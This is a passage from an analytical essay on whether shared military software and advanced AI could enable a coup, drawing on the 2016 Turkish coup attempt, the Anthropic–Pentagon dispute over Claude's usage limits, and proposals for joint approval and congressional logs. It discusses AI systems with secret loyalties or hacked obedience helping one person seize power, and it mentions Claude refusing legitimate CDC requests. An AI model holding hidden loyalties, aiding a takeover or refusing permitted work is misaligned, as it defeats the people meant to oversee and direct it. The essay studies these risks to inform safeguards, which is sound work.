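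Some of the plotters coordinated over the commercial app WhatsApp instead of military channels, as shown by messages that @trbrtc and @hasavrat (2016) translated in *Transcript Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group*. A later assessment, SETA's *July 15 Revisited*, cites the view that the plotters' orders did not flow properly and that their chain of command broke down.

Civilians also helped stop the coup. Shortly after midnight, Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, report that officials of his party in one district of Ankara contacted 105,000 members within half an hour, and that thousands of people then blocked the gate of the local army base so its tanks could not leave. In Istanbul, local authorities used about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades. Some soldiers surrendered rather than fire on civilians,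 but others fired or drove tanks over people. The dead included 173 civilians, 62 police officers and five soldiers who opposed the coup.

Orbach sees this as evidence against Singh's view that street protests don't stop coups. The plotters had captured the state broadcaster and read out their statement, as Singh's theory recommends, but still lost. Singh answers that they did it badly. A newscaster read an anonymous text, whereas a general who shows his face on television is risking his life, which persuades people that he expects to win. A captor working through software would have the same weakness as the newscaster, though he might now be able to fake a video of a general.

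The case can't settle the argument, because too many things went wrong for the plotters at once. Esen and Gumuscu think the attempt was weak from the start, since mid-level officers led it and the top commanders refused to join. RUSI's *A Coup to End Coups in Turkey?* warned soon afterwards that reliable detail was scarce and that the government had a strong interest in shaping the story. The Turkish case does establish that plotters can send orders to a whole army through its own system and still fail to command most of it.

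### Could machines replace the people a coup needs?

Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI would remove this obstacle. In established democracies, soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. Robots that fully replaced them might all obey one person, for example if the designers had given a leader too much authority. Secret loyalties or hacking could have the same result. Forethought adds that someone with exclusive access to very capable AI could secretly design and manufacture a new robot army without taking over the existing one.

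The argument applies to holding a country as well as attacking it. AI systems could do the work of officials who resigned and workers who went on strike. Davidson told AXRP that military rulers in Ghana eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how they governed. Rulers with capable enough machines would not need society's help to keep the country running.

A coup also wouldn't require every machine to be disloyal. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that someone with two thirds of an army ought to beat someone with one third. Davidson replied, citing Singh's theory, that the larger group may do nothing if its members don't know that the others also oppose the coup. He thinks it could be enough for 10 per cent of the machines to be secretly loyal to the coup's leader if the other 90 per cent were programmed to stay inactive in a constitutional crisis.

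That figure depends heavily on what the 90 per cent do. In Turkey the plotters needed most of the army to wait, and several commanders used the time to telephone one another. Machines programmed to defend the legal government, or to keep obeying commanders who defended it, would be a serious obstacle. They might be a greater obstacle than human soldiers, who have careers to protect and may back whichever side looks likely to win.

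Forethought points out that today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave legality to their human operators. Someone would therefore have to write the rule for when the software refuses an order. Armies may be unwilling to let machines decide which orders are lawful, and in a crisis even lawyers may disagree about who the legal government is. Rules that require several officers to approve an order seem more practical, because software can count approvals much more easily than it can interpret a constitution.

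Singh's theory is also in some tension with the emphasis on robots. If coups succeed because officers expect them to, extra firepower may add little. Capozza says that success rates are highest for the plotters with the least firepower. According to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Singh's book, all the high-level officers supported the coup in Moscow in 1991. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but they called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey.

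Davidson and his co-authors could fairly answer that this is their point, since obedient machines would have attacked. Past coups involved armies made of people, so they can't rule out a different outcome with machines. A better objection is that the full scenario requires robots that can search buildings, hold prisoners, repair other robots and work among angry crowds, and no army is known to have these in large numbers. With only partial automation, many people could still interfere, even if only by refusing to deliver ammunition.

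### What would have to change

Someone who controlled the software would control armed force only if armed machines accepted strike tasks in large numbers without a second person's approval. The machines would also need enough fuel and ammunition nearby, or other machines to resupply them, to keep operating after their own soldiers turned against them. This could happen first in air defence and drone units, where commanders already have strong reasons to save seconds.

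Such a force could destroy a government. To replace one, the captor would also need machines that could guard and detain people, or enough human followers to do it. A takeover by followers who used the network to confuse other units would need much less automation than one by a robot army. It is the more immediate danger because the software to mislead loyal units already exists.

The other units would also have to lose their independent ways of checking what they were told. Dündar still had one, because he could phone his corps commanders while the plotters were sending orders through MEDAS. An army that moved its telephones, message system, map and record of who commands whom onto one platform, with the same administrators, would make this condition easier for a captor to meet, even if it had no robots.

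## Does a shared network strengthen the person lawfully at the top?

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven now connects operators in forward units with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president, and called this "Unified Command from the White House to the Warfighter". For most purposes, an elected government should want this from its army. But safeguards against hackers and dishonest administrators wouldn't stop a president who meant to misuse the army. Other people would have to stop him by refusing his orders, delaying them or telling others about them.

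### Lawful orders and unlawful ones

By law, orders go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders. The chairman, though on Stanley's list, is an adviser who commands no forces. Below the combatant commanders, an order usually passes through several more headquarters before it reaches a company of soldiers, and each headquarters turns it into a more detailed order.

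Under military law, soldiers must obey lawful orders and presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. After American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed his captain's orders. A court-martial convicted him of murder anyway, and the appeal judges held that anyone of ordinary sense would have known such an order was illegal.

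That rule works for orders to shoot prisoners. A president trying to stay in office illegally would more likely tell one brigade to guard a television station and another to stay in barracks. Neither order looks criminal to the captain who receives it, and the captain can go to prison for refusing an order that a court later finds lawful.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president send troops when a state asks for help. The president can also act without a request to put down a rebellion, or to enforce federal law and protect constitutional rights when the ordinary authorities can't or won't. Dwight Eisenhower used the act in 1957 to get nine black students into a school in Little Rock, after the governor of Arkansas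 had used the state's National Guard to keep them out.

The wording is loose, and the president is the first to judge whether the conditions hold. Courts can step in. When Donald Trump tried to deploy the Guard in Chicago under a different law, a lower court blocked the deployment within a week, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to allow it while the lawsuit continued. Even a ruling that fast could come too late in a coup, since the Turkish attempt was over in a night.

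The 1878 Act does not cover Guard troops under a governor's command, which is their usual status. According to Harper, Maven is going to the National Guard Bureau, which coordinates the state forces from Washington but doesn't command them. Guard units respond to floods and wildfires and serve in foreign wars, so the bureau has ordinary reasons to want the software, and nothing public suggests that anyone there has misused it. But if the states' units appear on Maven, federal officials could track a governor's troops without asking the governor.

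### Fewer people between the president and the platoon

The story goes that at Copenhagen in 1801, Horatio Nelson held his telescope to his blind eye and said he could not see the signal to withdraw. He fought on and won. Mission command doctrine gives subordinates some of that latitude, and it also requires the commander to explain why he wants the result.

This gives nobody the right to reject the goal. It can help against abuse indirectly, because a colonel who knows why he is taking a crossroads may notice that the reason makes no sense. If he receives only a time and a set of coordinates, he has much less information for judging the order.

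McGiffin thinks the largest consequence of JADC2 will be less reliance on mid-level headquarters, which he calls "extraneous and cumbersome" on a connected battlefield. He also expects that autonomous machines may begin to replace subordinate units and so move control back up the chain. He wants small units near the fighting to have more freedom, so he isn't predicting that a president will direct every platoon. But the officers he would do without are generals and colonels, who have staffs, lawyers and enough standing to call Washington and object. Without them, a leader would have fewer people to persuade, and fewer still if targeting cells also need fewer people.

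Presidents could reach far down the chain of command long before Maven. In May 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American cargo ship *Mayaguez*, a pilot circling a fishing boat reported that he might be seeing Caucasians on deck. The message reached Gerald Ford in a White House meeting, and he decided against sinking the boat. The ship's crew were on board, so direct contact with the pilot probably saved their lives. The White House improvised that contact for one boat, but software can now make it available every day for thousands of units. A shared network would also make it harder for a general to hide a massacre from the president.

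A shared network may also make officers easier to replace. A president can lawfully relieve a general who objects, but the successor used to need time to learn where everything was and whom to call. If the map, the plans and the permissions all belong to the post, the successor can log in and continue the work. This helps an army whose general has been killed, but it would also help a president who wants a general more willing to comply.

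A shared network may also change where an officer in doubt gets advice. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, as a defence secretary may do. The dismissals were widely known in the services. Stanley told Congress that some of the department's AI agents now give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". That could help a lieutenant at a remote post with no lawyer nearby. But somebody in the department writes the agent's instructions, and a change to them would affect everyone who consulted it without making the news.

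### Who reads the logs

A commander with a live map can see which brigade has moved, and the system's logs may show who opened an order and when. Commanders need this information in a war, but a leader giving unlawful orders could use it to find officers who were hesitating and replace them before they had spoken to one another. Officers also couldn't pretend to have missed an order, as Nelson did at Copenhagen, if the leader could see that they had read it.

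The log also records what the leader did. An order given through Maven should leave a record with a name and a time, which a spoken order may not. Subordinates who expect investigators to read the log have a reason to refuse an order, or at least to ask for it in writing.

The threat of prosecution would probably deter the president less than it would deter subordinates. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Courts have not settled how far this immunity covers military orders. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

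The other difficulty is finding a reviewer for the logs whom the president can't remove. The Pentagon's inspector general would be the obvious choice, but Trump dismissed the incumbent in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Logs that only the president's appointees can open will be more useful for watching his subordinates than for watching him.

### When a supplier refused

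Companies that supply the software are outside the chain of command, so they might be able to refuse where an officer couldn't. Anthropic, whose model Claude was the only language model in Maven, tested this in 2026.

The Pentagon had been using a version of Claude made for national security work since March 2025, on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

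Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a separate reason for each limit. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, given the harm a mistake could do. He argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough from surveillance, because AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

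Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" when the two sides met on 24 February, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

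Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential, an inconsistency that Judge Rita Lin later held against the government. Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

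The courts have split. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

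The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, in which he told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports that the designation bars Claude from Pentagon contracts for certain sensitive systems but leaves contractors free to use it elsewhere.

Meanwhile, at the end of August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By early October it had stopped using Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying the BBC. It missed its original target of late August because Claude was built into so many systems.

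### How much a supplier's refusal is worth

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits. The district court found it undisputed that the limits were purely contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or how it used the answers, and it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. This answers Michael's main fear, which the government later backed away from. But it also means Anthropic might never have found out if officials had used Claude for a forbidden purpose.

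If a model is trained to refuse certain requests, nobody at the company has to monitor its use. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Such refusals would be harder for a president to get around quickly. They would also interfere with legitimate work, as they did at the CDC, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it and can reject one that refuses too much.

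Forethought argued in a 2025 study that a supplier's terms of service would be hard for a power-hungry leader to remove, because governments cannot change them on their own. The Pentagon didn't need to change Anthropic's terms, because it could buy from other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX all reached agreements to put their models on classified networks. Forethought was more confident about terms that the technology itself enforces, but Anthropic's were not of that kind, so its dispute with the Pentagon did not test them.

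In a remark quoted by CSIS, Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it would never happen again. He was right to want alternatives, since a faulty model or a bankrupt company would otherwise leave commanders without a replacement. But having several interchangeable models also weakens each supplier's power to refuse, because a leader turned down by one can ask another.

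The best argument for the government's side is about democracy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the institute's brief for the Pentagon, the only one an outside group filed in support. The institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could switch off an army's software during a war would hold the kind of power that makes suppliers possible captors. Its next chief executive might use that power for worse reasons.

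That argument is convincing about military operations, and Amodei largely conceded it, but it is less convincing about the word "lawful". The government's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a new kind of surveillance is lawful, and a court may not hear about a classified programme for years. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind every supplier and every president, and no company would need a veto. The judges in the majority also relied on the unpredictability of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". The government admitted in the California case that this was no truer of Claude than of other such models, so it is a poor reason for singling out Anthropic.

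The dispute delayed the Pentagon by some months and put its demands into public court records. It also led to a 59-page ruling, which an officer's refusal would not have done. But Anthropic says the designation threatened billions of dollars in revenue. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for saying no. Executives at those companies will presumably consider that risk in their next negotiation.

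### Two keys and one president

The best-known rule requiring several people to agree on the use of force is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. No one may be alone with a weapon, and two officers must act together to launch a missile from its silo. The rule protects well against a rogue officer, a thief or a spy.

The president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of the defense secretary, the generals or Congress. The officers below him check that the order really came from him. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later forced him to retire.

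Senior officers say they would refuse an illegal nuclear order. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said he would have told the president that he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know.

Requiring a second officer in the cell to approve Maven strikes or Lattice tasks would likewise stop a hacker with one stolen account and most dishonest administrators, but a president could order both officers to approve. A law passed in December 2024 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This keeps people in the process, but their job is still to carry out the decision.

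### Could anyone else hold a key?

Forethought's researchers want orders to military AI systems to require joint approval, perhaps with a judge able to veto them, so that no single person can direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. In their scenario, a head of state gets his army to buy robots during a crisis with a rival power. The robots must obey both the law and him, but nobody specifies which takes priority.

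In the United States, the Constitution is an obstacle to this because it makes the president commander-in-chief of all the forces. The number of machines that counts as "enough" is also hard to set, since a few hundred armed drones might kill most of a government's leaders. A narrower rule seems more workable. Congress could require joint approval only for armed autonomous systems operating inside the United States, where there is usually more time to get approval than in a foreign battle. The rule could exempt shooting down incoming missiles and aircraft.

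The second approver would still be someone the president can dismiss. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line fired the prosecutor that evening. Software could impose a delay that the Justice Department's rules did not. If a new approver's key started to work only after three days, a president would gain nothing that night by firing the old approver. Deputies who already held keys could cover for an approver who was ill or dead. The people who administer the keys would also need protection from dismissal.

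Nixon had the prosecutor fired that evening, but the public outcry soon forced him to accept a new one, and the House began looking into impeachment. Joint approval may restrain leaders mainly by forcing them to overrule somebody in public.

Opening the logs to Congress would serve the same purpose. Forethought recommends sharing information about military AI with legislators from all the major parties, and suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Members of Congress could not stop an order within an hour, but they could call commanders and go on television, and loyal officers in Turkey needed little more than that. The obvious risk is leaks. A log of current operations is about the most sensitive document an army has, and the law on covert action already lets a president limit notice in extraordinary cases to eight congressional leaders.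 Congress could ask for less, such as an automatic notice whenever anyone gives an armed system a task inside the country. If the system also sent a routine signal every day, a missing signal would warn Congress that a president might have had the notices switched off.

The defence bills of 2026 address accountability through provisions on the Pentagon's cybersecurity and on who oversees its AI office. These provisions would not require a second person to approve an order or give legislators access to a log.
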